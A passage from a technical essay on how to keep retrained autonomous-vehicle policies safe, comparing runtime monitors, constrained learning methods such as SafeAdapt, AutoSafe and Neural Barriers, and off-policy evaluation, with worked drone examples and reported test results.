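Here x is the vehicle's current state, u is the proposed command, and f is a model that predicts the next state from x and u. The left side is the change in the safety margin over one step. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use. If the margin starts at zero or above, this rule keeps it there.

Suppose α is 0.1, the drone receives 20 commands a second, and its brakes act without delay. At 10 m/s its braking distance is 12.5 metres, so 30 metres from an obstacle it has a margin of 17.5 metres, and one step may use up to 1.75 metres of that. Holding its speed uses 0.5 metres and accelerating at 4 m/s² uses about 1 metre, so the rule allows both. At 20 metres from the obstacle, one step may use only 0.75 metres, so the drone can hold its speed but cannot accelerate that hard. It has to slow down once it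 is closer than 17.5 metres.

When a command breaks the rule, a safety filter usually replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the rule, so the policy keeps partial control. The guarantee holds only if the drone starts out safe, the model f is accurate, and the motors can always carry out some command that satisfies the rule. Schoellig and colleagues note that b is generally hard to construct for vehicles with complicated dynamics. Some filters avoid this problem by searching at every step for a backup path that ends somewhere safe, which takes more onboard computing. Engineers can also train b from data, but that method belongs to the case for constraining the learning itself.

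### Evidence from simulation and real vehicles

Phan and colleagues tested the central claim by changing a policy many times under the same monitor. Their simulated rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Whenever the backup was in control, a training program adjusted the policy, penalising commands that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable set. The monitor stepped in during 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to 70,974 updates. They did not verify any of the resulting policies, but the design still guaranteed that the rover would not hit anything.

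The updates also improved the policy. The researchers tested several versions of it from the same 1,000 starting points without letting the monitor intervene, and counted the runs in which it would have intervened.

| Updates to the policy | Runs in which the monitor would have stepped in | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 |
| About 20,000 | 79 | 872 |
| About 50,000 | 43 | 907 |
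| About 71,000 | 8 | 970 |

This is good evidence that the switching logic works when its assumptions hold. But the rover was simulated, so its braking and sensors matched the monitor's model. The obstacles were also in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar terrain.

Nesti and colleagues tried a Simplex design on a real rover in a laboratory corridor. A neural network steered, while the monitor ran in an isolated part of the same computer. As obstacles came closer, the monitor capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. To check the distances ahead of the rover, the team drove it at an obstacle at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s. Testing near top speed is a good way to make a monitor independent of the policy, because retraining cannot raise the hardware's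 top speed. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

The closest precedent in routine aviation is the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system. It compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 deaths, and hard manoeuvres can make pilots lose consciousness. Nobody has to certify the system again when a squadron gets a new pilot. Supporters of runtime assurance want to treat a new policy in much the same way, although a newly retrained policy has not passed a flying course as a pilot has.

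*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests on the X-62A, over five flights in September 2024, of a monitor based on barrier functions. The system mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the safety margin shrinks, instead of switching abruptly. It finds that margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them.

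The team counted all 14 tests as successes. The results support using such a monitor on a fast aircraft, especially since the pilot was deliberately trying to break the limits. But the system supervised a human throughout, so the flights did not test it with a learned policy or after an update. In earlier trials, the same method brought a small quadrotor, also under human command, to a stop from over 100 km/h before it crossed a virtual fence.

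### Monitors depend on sensors and models

A monitor can prevent a collision only if its sensors detect the obstacle in time. Suppose the drone's distance sensor has a range of 20 metres. At 14 m/s the drone needs 27.3 metres to stop, so even a monitor that takes speed into account would brake too late. It would have to hold the drone below about 11.9 m/s wherever an obstacle might lie just out of range, which would remove some of the benefit of the faster policy.

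The braking figure can also be wrong. If a heavier camera and worn propellers reduce braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the drone needs 35.5 metres to stop from 14 m/s. A monitor still using the old figure would trigger braking 27.3 metres from the obstacle, and the drone would hit it at about 7 m/s.

The X-62A flights gave a mild example of this problem. The monitor's model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. In that model, limiting the pilot's command to 4 g keeps the aircraft within 4 g. In flight, the measured force exceeded the limits by fractions of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to delay between the command and the aircraft's response. The mathematical guarantee had ruled out any overshoot, though the tests still counted as successes.

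A trusted backup can be worse than the policy it replaces if its own model is wrong. *Intelligent Cooperative Control Architecture*, by Geramifard, Redding and How, describes a simulated drone crossing a grid with danger zones. A conventional planner whose model left out the wind chose the shortest path, close to the zones, and the drone completed 29% of its missions. The best policy for the windy grid made wider turns and completed 80%. The researchers still had a good reason to pair a planner with a learner, because a learner exploring on its own might send a drone with little fuel to a distant place. However, the planner could rule out only the dangers that its model included.

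Supporters reply that engineers can allow for such errors more easily in a simple monitor than in a large network. They can assume weak braking, add distance for sensor error and measure real stops on worn drones. In another experiment, Nesti and colleagues built a monitor for a real pendulum that a motor balances upright. They varied the numbers in their model by 5% and checked states along the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup could handle every state they checked, although they acknowledged that checking a sample is not an absolute guarantee.

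However, wider safety margins can make a vehicle stop needlessly. The rover's corridor was only about 2 metres wide, and wider safety zones at the sides would have caused many such stops. An operator whose drones keep stopping this way will be tempted to reduce the margins that protect against errors in the model.

The monitor also needs to keep working when the policy's equipment fails. On the rover, the network and the monitor relied on the same laser distance sensor, so a laser failure would have affected both. A camera failure would not have stopped the monitor from sensing its surroundings, because the camera was used only to recognise a marker at the end of the course. The survey *Physical AI* warns that a shared power supply, memory or position estimate can disable a policy and its safeguards together. A monitor should also treat old data as a fault, because at 14 m/s a vehicle gets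 7 metres closer to an obstacle in the half second after a reading.

### When no safe backup exists

Stopping is a good backup for a slow rover on a flat floor. But a drone whose motors lose power falls, and a drone that hovers to wait for help uses up its battery. Waymo's driverless taxis blocked traffic when they stopped during the San Francisco power failure. An underwater vehicle may be able to surface in an emergency, unless it is under ice or a ship.

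A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the X-62A's backup was a turn. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the angle of bank. An unmanned aircraft flying at 25 m/s and banking at 45 degrees has a turning radius of about 64 metres, so it needs a width of about 127 metres to turn round. If it enters a valley 100 metres wide and cannot climb out, a level turn at that speed and bank will not prevent a crash.

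Supporters would answer that the monitor should never have let the aircraft into the valley. The recoverable set excludes states with no safe way out, so a correct monitor acts while the aircraft can still turn back. This works against fixed hazards on an accurate map, but it protects less well against a sudden engine failure or another aircraft appearing from behind a ridge, since either can put the vehicle outside the recoverable set even when the policy has made no error.

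In some missions the recoverable set may also be too small for useful work. If a bridge inspection requires flying between girders with no room to stop in a gust, the monitor will block that flight. The operator then has to find a better backup controller, give up that part of the inspection, or rely on evidence about the policy itself, as it would have without a monitor.

### How overrides can hide a worsening policy

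A monitor that works well can conceal forgetting. With a monitor, the drone that turned later with each update would stop in front of the obstacle instead of hitting it. The operator would still record no collisions, even though the policy had lost an important skill.

This matters because no monitor is perfect. Suppose the invented fleet's monitor fails to prevent a collision once in every 1,000 times it has to act. Under the old policy it acts once every 100 flight hours, so the fleet can expect one collision in 100,000 hours, or about 19 years. After an update the monitor has to act 20 times as often, so the expected rate rises to one collision in 5,000 hours, or about one a year. A month after the update, there would still be a 92% chance that the fleet had had no collisions, but the monitor would already be intervening about 20 times a week instead of once.

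The operator should therefore count each intervention as a fault in the policy, and make a rise in interventions one of the conditions for halting a release. It should also test each candidate in simulation with the monitor switched off, much as Phan and colleagues did with their rover, so that a late turn shows up as a collision.

Overrides can also spoil the data for the next update. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues compared two ways of handling a bad command during training. In the first, the backup's command replaced the policy's, and the training program learned from the replacement. In the second, the program kept the policy's own command as an example and attached a large penalty to it. After a million training steps, the researchers gave each policy 1,000 test runs. Every run with the first method ended in a command that would have taken the pendulum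 out of the recoverable set, after about 15 of the 500 steps on average, while no run with the second method did. Both results held for two training algorithms.

The same problem could arise between missions. If a drone's log contains only the commands that reached the motors, a flight in which the monitor intervened ten times looks like ten examples of good flying. The log should also include the commands that the monitor blocked. SafeAdapt, from Anisimov and colleagues, restricts the update instead of overriding commands at runtime, so it belongs with the case for constraining the learning itself.

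### Retesting the policy, monitor and backup together

The monitor on the drone whose speed rose from 10 to 14 m/s depended on the policy, but nobody had written that down. The monitor on Nesti and colleagues' rover had a similar dependence, which they did state. They accepted narrow safety zones at the sides partly because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. They then doubled the network's output to imitate a cyberattack. The rover weaved more and came close enough to the walls for the monitor to limit its speed, but it finished the course without an emergency stop. This was a good result, but a single reported run does not establish that the side zones are wide enough for every policy that drives at 2 m/s.

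Some monitors depend on the policy by design. *Physical AI* describes one called Sentinel, which checks for erratic behaviour by comparing a policy's successive actions. Suppose engineers set the alarm on such a monitor so that the old policy triggers it in 1% of normal flights. A new policy that corrects its course more briskly might trigger it in 10%, and pilots might start to ignore the alarm. A smoother policy could fail without triggering it. The engineers would need to recalibrate the alarm with data from the new policy.

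Even a change that doesn't alter the vehicle's path can affect when the monitor switches to the backup controller. In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the slowest exchange between the network and the controller took 3.98 milliseconds, and the limit was 4. A retrained network that ran 1% slower could have missed that deadline. The monitor would have treated this as a fault and switched to the backup. Switching is safe for a pendulum, but on a drone it may happen at a bad moment.

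*Physical AI* recommends checking monitors and filters whenever a new policy goes into use. For the invented fleet, these checks might include the following.

| Change in the update | Assumption that may fail | Joint test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flies faster | Drone can stop within the monitor's braking distance | Trigger the backup at the new top speed |
| Policy banks more steeply | Backup can recover from the drone's usual angles | Start the backup from the steepest banks the candidate uses |
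| Network is larger | Commands arrive on time | Run the policy and monitor together on the drone's computer |
| Policy and monitor use new position software | Monitor's inputs are as accurate as before | Compare both with an independent measurement |
| Policy flies closer to obstacles | Controllers do not keep swapping | Fly repeated approaches and count the switches |

The last test matters because a vehicle can become unstable when control alternates between two controllers, even if each is stable on its own. The team should also feed the monitor the worst commands the vehicle can accept, as the X-62A's pilot did when he tried to break the altitude limits. The results of these tests remain useful after retraining if the vehicle and its sensors have not changed.

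If every update needs joint tests, each change to the policy requires some new evidence, contrary to the original claim. The operator can still save a lot of time. If the hypothetical operator retrains its drones for winter wind and their speed, equipment and range of manoeuvres stay the same, the proof of the braking rule still applies. The joint tests might take days, compared with four months for a full approval in the earlier example. But the monitor's guarantee covers only the hazards that engineers designed it to prevent. A monitor that prevents collisions with cables would not block the route over the footpath, so the operator would still need other evidence that the retrained drones avoid flying over people.

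## The case for constraining the learning itself

People who hold the fourth position claim that a vehicle may learn during operation, or return to service soon after retraining, if every change the learning can make provably keeps a stated safety property. For the inspection drone, the property might be that it always starts turning away from a cable while still at least 8 metres from it. This constraint is meant to stop the policy from getting worse, at least in the respects that matter for safety, whereas a monitor is triggered only after the policy has got worse. Engineers would do a single examination of the rule that limits the changes, instead of examining every new policy.

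Aviation regulators do not accept learning in operation, partly because nobody can predict what the policy will become. A proof that covered every policy the learning could reach would answer that objection. Such proofs exist, but they hold for mathematical models of vehicles, and how much they establish about real vehicles is disputed.

### Adaptive control and Lyapunov functions

Control engineers were adjusting controllers in flight decades before anyone used a neural network in flight. In adaptive control, the controller's structure stays fixed while an update law changes a few of its parameters.

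Suppose the invented drone has to hover beside a bridge pier while a steady wind pushes it sideways with an acceleration of d. The value of d is unknown, so the controller keeps an estimate, d̂. When the drone drifts sideways at speed v, the controller commands an acceleration of −v − d̂. The first term slows the drift and the second cancels the estimated wind, so v changes at the rate (d − d̂) − v. The update law changes d̂ at the rate γv, where γ sets how fast the controller learns, so the estimate rises for as long as the drone drifts downwind.

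A simulation could show whether the drone settles or swings ever more widely, but only for the winds that someone tried. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way in the 1890s to settle such questions for all cases at once. Engineers look for a quantity that is zero when everything is as it should be and positive otherwise, and then show that it can never rise. A marble rolling in a bowl behaves this way. Friction drains its energy, so it cannot climb higher than it started. For the drone, a suitable quantity, or Lyapunov function, is

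V = v² + (d − d̂)²/γ.

As the drone moves, the first term changes at the rate 2v(d − d̂) − 2v², and the second at the rate −2v(d − d̂). The parts containing the unknown wind cancel, leaving −2v², so V never rises, whatever the wind's strength.

This limits the drift. If a wind of 2 m/s² hits the drone while it is hovering with an estimate of zero, and γ is 4, V starts at 1. Since v² cannot exceed V, the drone never drifts faster than 1 m/s. Without the estimate, it would eventually drift at 2 m/s. If γ is 100, V starts at 0.04 and the limit falls to 0.2 m/s.

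The proof implies that faster learning is always better, but it assumes that the motors carry out each command at once. If they respond late, each correction is for a drift that has since changed. With γ at 4, a delay of more than about 0.23 seconds makes the swings grow instead of shrink. With γ at 100, a delay of a hundredth of a second is enough. The X-15's adaptive controller had similar trouble when it commanded the control surfaces to move faster than they could. The proof also assumes a steady wind, but a gust can raise V in an instant. Engineers can include delays and gusts in the model, but then they usually have to accept slower learning or a looser limit.

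A single number is also a crude description of wind, since the push on a real aircraft varies with the aircraft's speed and tilt. Neural-Fly (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) combined adaptive control with a neural network trained beforehand to describe how wind affects the aircraft. In flight, an update law changed only the coefficients that combined the network's outputs, so the part that learned stayed small enough to analyse. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural-Fly needed about 12 minutes of training flight in varied winds.

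The fixed part has to suit the winds the aircraft later meets. Schoellig and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of functions. If the functions are wrong for the vehicle, the model becomes overconfident, and adjusting the weights cannot correct this.

### SafeAdapt: a certified region for the weights

Retraining a navigation policy changes thousands of numerical weights, and no simple law governs the changes. SafeAdapt, the method from Anisimov and colleagues, lets the training program make any changes within a limit on how far each weight may move. In Frozen Lake, one of their two test tasks, a policy steers a figure across a grid of ice squares to a goal, one square at a time, and must avoid holes. The engineers train the policy on one lake, then retrain it for another with the holes in different places. They want proof that the retrained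 policy would still be safe on the first lake.

The engineers begin by labelling unsafe actions. A program can use a short rule, such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe", to list every square with at least one dangerous move and mark those moves. The engineers need only a way to recognise forbidden moves, not a full model of how the world behaves.

Next, a program looks for a box of safe weights around the original policy, in which each weight may rise or fall by up to its own fixed amount. To check a box, the program uses interval bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, a toy policy might give a safe move a score of 3 and an unsafe one a score of 1, where each score is a weight. If both weights may vary by up to 0.9, the safe score is at least 2.1 and the unsafe score at most 1.9, so every policy in the box makes the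 safe move. If they may vary by up to 1.1, the ranges overlap and the check fails. The program makes the box as large as it can while the check still passes.

The actual check uses probabilities, because a square may have several safe moves. When there are two, Anisimov and colleagues require their combined probability to exceed two-thirds. The unsafe move then has less than a third and at least one safe move has more than a third, so a policy that picks the likeliest move picks a safe one. A simple majority would not guarantee this. In their example, the two safe moves have 38% and 23% and the unsafe one has 39%, so the policy picks the unsafe move.

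The engineers then retrain for the new lake. After each training step, the program checks every weight and moves any that has left the box back to the nearest edge. The policy is safe on the first lake after every step, and nobody has to verify it again.

The invented drone with a single weight, w, turned at 10w metres from an obstacle, and training on flights in open country shrank w by 5% at each update. If the drone must turn at 8 metres or more, the safe box might run from 0.8 to 1.2. The first four updates take w from 1 to 0.81. The fifth would take it to 0.77, but clipping returns it to 0.8, and does the same after every later update. Because the box stays centred on the original policy, repeated small changes cannot move w outside it.

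Elastic weight consolidation, the established method that Anisimov and colleagues used for comparison, discourages change without forbidding it. It adds a penalty that grows with the square of each weight's distance from its old value and is stronger for more important weights. In the drone's case, one penalty would pull w towards 0 and another would pull it back towards 1. If the second were three times as strong, w would settle at 0.75 and the drone would turn at 7.5 metres. If it were nine times as strong, the drone would turn at 9 metres, which is safe. An engineer can calculate the right strength for one weight, but there is no such simple calculation for a large network, and a large enough reward can outweigh any penalty.

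### What SafeAdapt's tests found

In the second task, Poisoned Apple, the policy collects good apples on a grid and avoids poisoned ones. The team retrained ten policies with each method, and the table shows the averages. A state is risky if at least one move from it is unsafe.

| Task and method | Risky states handled safely, old task | Runs with no unsafe move, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
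|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before retraining | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
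| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt's proof prevented a serious loss of safety on the old task without reducing performance on the new one. Elastic weight consolidation halved the number of risky squares that the policy got wrong, but four in ten policies still led the agent into a hole, even though they received a signal identifying the lake.

The Poisoned Apple results are less dramatic but closer to the problem an operator faces. With all three methods, every run on the old task was safe, so an operator who judged the policies by their completed missions would have seen no difference in safety. But two of the methods left the policy with wrong choices in 7% of the risky states, which those runs did not expose. SafeAdapt removed these errors, though its reward on the old task fell by more than half, as it did with ordinary retraining. The proof covered avoiding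 poisoned apples but not collecting good ones.

The team also tried larger lakes, up to eight squares by eight. SafeAdapt kept perfect safety on the old lake at every size, but its performance on the new lake dropped modestly at the largest size. That drop may reflect the method's main limitation, which is that the box may not contain a policy good at the new task. Interval bounds tend to make the box smaller than necessary because they treat each range as if it could reach its extreme independently of the others, and this exaggeration grows with every layer of the network.

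### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the original task. If the hypothetical operator certified its summer policy and retrained it for winter, the retrained policy would provably remain safe in summer conditions, but the proof would not cover ice on the camera or gusts around a pier. The operator could also label the winter hazards and certify a second region, but it would then need a policy that lay in both regions. Anisimov and colleagues leave long sequences of tasks to later work.

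It also assumes that the policy always takes its top-rated action. Many training methods instead have the policy pick actions at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so that it explores. If a risky square has only one safe move, the certificate requires only that this move have just over half the probability, so an exploring policy could still make an unsafe move almost half the time. SafeAdapt therefore suits retraining in simulation between missions. A vehicle that learned by trial in the real world would need other protection while it explored.

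The labels cover only the immediate result of each action. On a grid, a figure next to a hole can always step away, but a drone flying at 10 m/s needs 14.5 metres to stop. By the time its next action would cause a collision, it may have no safe action left. The method assumes that a safe action is always available. For a vehicle with momentum, the labels would have to mark any action that takes it outside the recoverable set. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving labels from a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. However, building a shield typically requires a model of the surroundings, and much of SafeAdapt's appeal is that it doesn't need such a model.

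### AutoSafe: blending in a proven controller

Two other methods from 2026 are meant for learning during operation. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe AutoSafe, which Lui Sha helped to develop from his Simplex architecture. Instead of switching between the learned policy and the backup, AutoSafe mixes their commands:

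command = (1 − λ) × policy's command + λ × backup's command.

The share λ depends on a safety margin m, which is 1 when the vehicle is well inside its safe region and 0 at the edge:

λ = (e^{p(1 − m)} − 1)/(e^p − 1).

At the edge, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The number p sets how sharply the backup's share of control rises as the vehicle approaches the edge, and the policy learns p along with everything else.

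Blending the policy's command with the backup's is meant to help the policy learn. When a switch replaces the policy's command, the vehicle does the same thing whatever the policy proposed, so the training program gets little information about which proposals would have been better. A blended command still depends on the policy's proposal. Cao and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with the target up to 20 cm from the point to which the backup steers. With switching, the backup's interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 steps when the target was 10 or 20 cm away. With blending, the policy kept reducing its reliance on the backup.

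The safety guarantee comes from the backup, whose recoverable set engineers compute using a Lyapunov function for a simplified, linear model of the vehicle. No proof covers the blended command before the vehicle reaches the edge of that set, and the learned p can change that command greatly. Suppose a drone has a tenth of its margin left, the policy commands acceleration towards a cable at 4 m/s², and the backup commands braking at the same rate. If p is 5, the drone brakes at about 0.8 m/s². If p is 25, the largest value the team allowed, it accelerates towards the cable at about 3.3 m/s² and depends on the backup to take over at the edge.

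In simulation, AutoSafe had no safety violations in five training runs on each of four tasks. One task was to fly a quadrotor to a point less than 2 metres away without leaving a box 10 metres wide and 5 metres high. On this task, unconstrained learning averaged 2,437 violations, and a design that switches to a backup averaged 50. AutoSafe also earned far more reward than either. The switching design used the same type of certified backup as AutoSafe, with the same threshold, so the certificate alone did not prevent violations on this task. AutoSafe's earlier, gentler intervention probably made the difference. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result that does not follow from the proof.

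The physical test used a real cart and pole. A small onboard computer ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation retrained it and periodically sent new versions. Cao and colleagues describe the learning as safe over three runs, with the backup used less as the policy improved. This shows that the method is fast enough for real hardware. However, a cart on a track can move in only two directions, and three runs are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

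### Neural Barriers: learning the wind with a margin of error

Neural Barriers keeps the safety rule fixed and learns the forces missing from the vehicle's model. The rule is a control barrier function, whose guarantee can fail if the model omits the wind. A small neural network estimates the missing force from recent flight data, and the system retrains it about twice a second.

Pan and colleagues use a technique called conformal prediction to measure how wrong the estimate has recently been. In a simple version, the system collects the last 100 prediction errors and finds the value that 90 of them stayed below. If that value is 0.5 m/s² and the network predicts a push of 2 m/s² towards an obstacle, the controller prepares for 2.5 m/s². Pan and colleagues give newer errors more weight because the wind changes. When the network is predicting badly, the margin widens and the drone keeps further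 away from obstacles.

AutoSafe's guarantee for its backup is absolute, but it covers only a simplified vehicle. The guarantee for Neural Barriers allows for differences between the vehicle and its model, but it holds only with a stated probability, and only if the force missing from the model does not vary too abruptly as the vehicle moves. A 90% setting means that the true force may lie outside the margin up to a tenth of the time, not that the flight has a 90% chance of being safe. Most of these misses will be harmless, because the barrier acts well before a collision.

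The physical tests used a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight indoors while three fans blew air at it at 7.6 m/s. It had to stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles. The table gives averages over five flights with each controller.

| Controller | Flight time inside the 1 m limit | Average distance from obstacle's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case allowance for wind, no learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
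| Adaptive control with a simple formula for the wind | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand on 150 seconds | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| The same, trained on another 150 seconds | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The 53% came from an adaptive controller whose formula did not fit the disturbance. Neural Barriers did far better but still broke the limit. In a 150-second flight, 0.38% is about half a second and 1.43% is about two seconds. The version that began learning after 4 seconds came closest, at roughly 12 cm inside the limit. Pan and colleagues write that safety held throughout the flights with advance training, but their measurements show violations in those flights too.

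The last two rows amount to a between-mission update. After the second round of training, the drone flew closer to the obstacles, which was the purpose of learning. But it also spent more than three times as long inside the limit. Each row covers five flights, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, an operator who trusted the proof and skipped the comparison would have missed a possible regression.

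The proof also does not strictly apply to these flights. Pan and colleagues proved their theorem for a wide margin of error, but flew with a narrower one that they estimated from successive measurements, because the proven margin can make the vehicle too cautious. In one simulation with a changing disturbance, the vehicle stayed an average of 2.6 metres from the obstacle with the proven margin and 0.4 metres with the estimated one. The worst-case controller, which learned no model, averaged 1.6 metres, so in that test the proven margin more than cancelled the benefit of learning. In some of the other simulations, the proven margin did better than the worst-case controller.

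### From small tasks to cameras, wind and traffic

The inspection drone steers partly by camera, and SafeAdapt needs a list of every risky state. Camera images have too many possible states to list. Even for a grey image 64 pixels square with 256 shades, the number of possible images is nearly 10,000 digits long. Engineers could avoid this by certifying only the part of the policy that works from a few measurements, such as distance and speed, which separate vision software would supply. The certificate would then show that the drone acts safely on the measurements it is given. If the vision software overlooks a cable, the drone will fly into it without breaking the certified rule.

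The Neural Barriers tests avoided the problem differently, by flying the drone in a room where a motion-capture system tracked it 120 times a second, a laptop sent its commands, and the controller knew where the obstacles were. A drone under a bridge has none of these advantages. The theorem also requires a limit on how abruptly a disturbance such as wind can change, which is harder to set outdoors. Few operators could state one for the eddies behind a bridge pier, and a cautious guess would widen the margin and keep the drone too far away to take its photographs.

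Traffic may be the hardest case, because the danger of an action depends on what other people do next. SafeAdapt treats an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to harm. If a cyclist beside a car might swerve, every action open to the car, including braking, could count as unsafe, but the method requires at least one safe action in every state. Engineers could tolerate small risks instead, but they would then have to estimate how people behave, and the certificate would be only as reliable as that estimate. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that moving obstacles may require the safe region to change during operation. They have tested this with moving intruders in simulation.

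Proponents reply that every proof in engineering is about a model, including the proof of a conventional monitor's braking rule. Neural Barriers at least measures its model's error continuously and adjusts the safety margin to match. An operator who wanted fewer violations could set the drone's minimum distance to 1.2 metres instead of 1 metre and expect most of the intrusions to fall within the extra 20 cm.

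They also point out that learning can be limited to certain parts of the vehicle's system. An operator could freeze the vision software and the route planner, and let only the wind estimate or a few controller settings change. Schoellig and colleagues describe methods that tune such settings in a few trials on the real vehicle, with guarantees that come from the structure of the controller. A bad wind estimate also causes noticeable drift within seconds, whereas a bad change to a camera-based policy may go unnoticed until the drone encounters a particular cable in a particular light.

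This reply is convincing for the lower layers of control, where few numbers change and their effects are easy to measure. It is much less convincing for a guidance policy retrained on camera images, which is the kind of update most operators want. For such policies, a certified region is better seen as protection against forgetting, and the operator would still have to test for other types of failure. The region could also set a firm limit on a hazard such as flight over people's heads, which no number of extra photographs could outweigh, but someone would first have to label such flight as unsafe.

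## How much evidence an updated policy needs

Suppose the invented fleet has flown 5,200 hours in a year without losing control of a drone, and its operator then retrains the policy. All of those hours were flown with the old weights. People who want to certify every version consider the retrained policy a new product whose record starts at zero. Supporters of frequent updates see it as a slightly changed version of a proven policy and want most of the old record to count. Those who rely on a monitor or on constrained learning expect a proof to carry over even if the record doesn't. A new version could need days or years of evidence, depending on which view is right.

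### Estimating a candidate's performance from recorded flights

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a candidate policy would perform, using data recorded under a different policy. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to recorded flights that the candidate would have been likely to make.

Suppose the current policy passes a tree on the left in 80 flights out of 100 and on the right in the other 20, choosing at random. Flights on the left score 10 points and flights on the right score 20. A candidate policy, which has never flown, would go left half the time. To estimate its score, each recorded flight on the left counts as 0.5/0.8, or 0.625 of a flight, and each one on the right counts as 0.5/0.2, or 2.5 flights. The weighted average is 15 points, which is what the candidate would score.

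A real flight involves many choices, so the weights multiply. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, write the weight of a flight with T steps as

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in situation s. The estimate of the candidate's score is the average of w × R over all recorded flights, where R is the score of each flight. On average this gives the right answer, and it uses the real outcomes of whole flights, which a replay test cannot do.

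The multiplication can also make the estimate unreliable. If the candidate is 1.1 times as likely as the current policy to take each recorded action, a flight of 50 steps has a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the weight is about 0.005. A few flights can then dominate the estimate, and a different set of recordings could give a very different result.

Most flights would have a mixture of high and low ratios, so the problem would grow more slowly but still remain. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1.1 or 0.9. After 50 steps, 100 recorded flights give about as much evidence as 61 flights by the candidate itself. After 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds at 20 commands a second, it takes about 21,000 recorded flights to match one by the candidate.

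Many vehicles also run policies that always issue their top-rated command. If the candidate's command differs, the log contains no flight with that command, so every weight is zero. The operator could collect such flights by adding random variation to the current policy's commands, but that would be hazardous near a power line. The method works better for a route planner that makes five choices in a mission, some of them at random, because five ratios of 1.1 multiply to only about 1.6.

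### High-confidence policy improvement

A reviewer can't judge from an estimate alone how wrong it might be. Thomas and his co-authors had already shown in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) how to calculate a lower confidence bound on a candidate's score. Their policy-improvement method uses such bounds to decide whether to change the policy at all.

The operator chooses a minimum average score, such as the current policy's, and an acceptable chance of error, δ, such as 5%. The program uses a fifth of the recorded flights to find one promising candidate policy. It then uses the reserved four-fifths to calculate a score that the candidate should exceed with 95% confidence. If that score is at least the minimum, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and the current policy stays in use. The program tests only one candidate on the reserved flights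 because testing two could double the chance of approving a bad one.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest makes no assumption about how the weighted scores are distributed, and the other two get tighter bounds from assumptions that are only approximately true. In a standard simulation of an underpowered car that has to climb out of a valley, the strictest method found an improvement from 900 recorded attempts, or from 400 with an extra step against overfitting. The least demanding method needed as few as 50. Fewer than 0.6% of the policies that method classified as safe in the simulation were worse than the minimum, well within the 5% allowed. The researchers saw no such errors in their other two tests, a small grid and a system for choosing web advertisements.

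These results are encouraging for problems with short sequences or minor mistakes. The grid task lasted at most ten steps, and a bad choice of advertisement loses a sale. The guarantee also concerns an average, so a candidate could pass if it took better photographs but handled gusts worse. It also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the log. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change, as they do between summer and winter.

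The risk of accepting a bad policy also accumulates over repeated updates. The 2015 paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k updates at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this limit to kδ. With monthly updates and a δ of 5%, the limit after a year is 60% instead of 10%. To keep the risk for the whole year to 5%, the operator would have to set δ at about 0.4% for each update, which takes more data.

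### AERIS: learning from drone logs

Some researchers give up the confidence bound and instead try to keep the candidate policy close to actions that appear in the log. Wang and colleagues designed one such method, AERIS, to avoid the dangerous trial flights described earlier.

AERIS learns from a fixed log of 1,000 simulated flights of 200 steps each. In each flight, three drones serve users on the ground and track targets, and they are supposed to stay 30 metres apart. A network called a critic learns from the log to predict the whole team's score. The training program then tries small changes to each drone's actions. It moves the policy further towards a change if the critic predicts a large gain, and less far if the change differs greatly from familiar actions.

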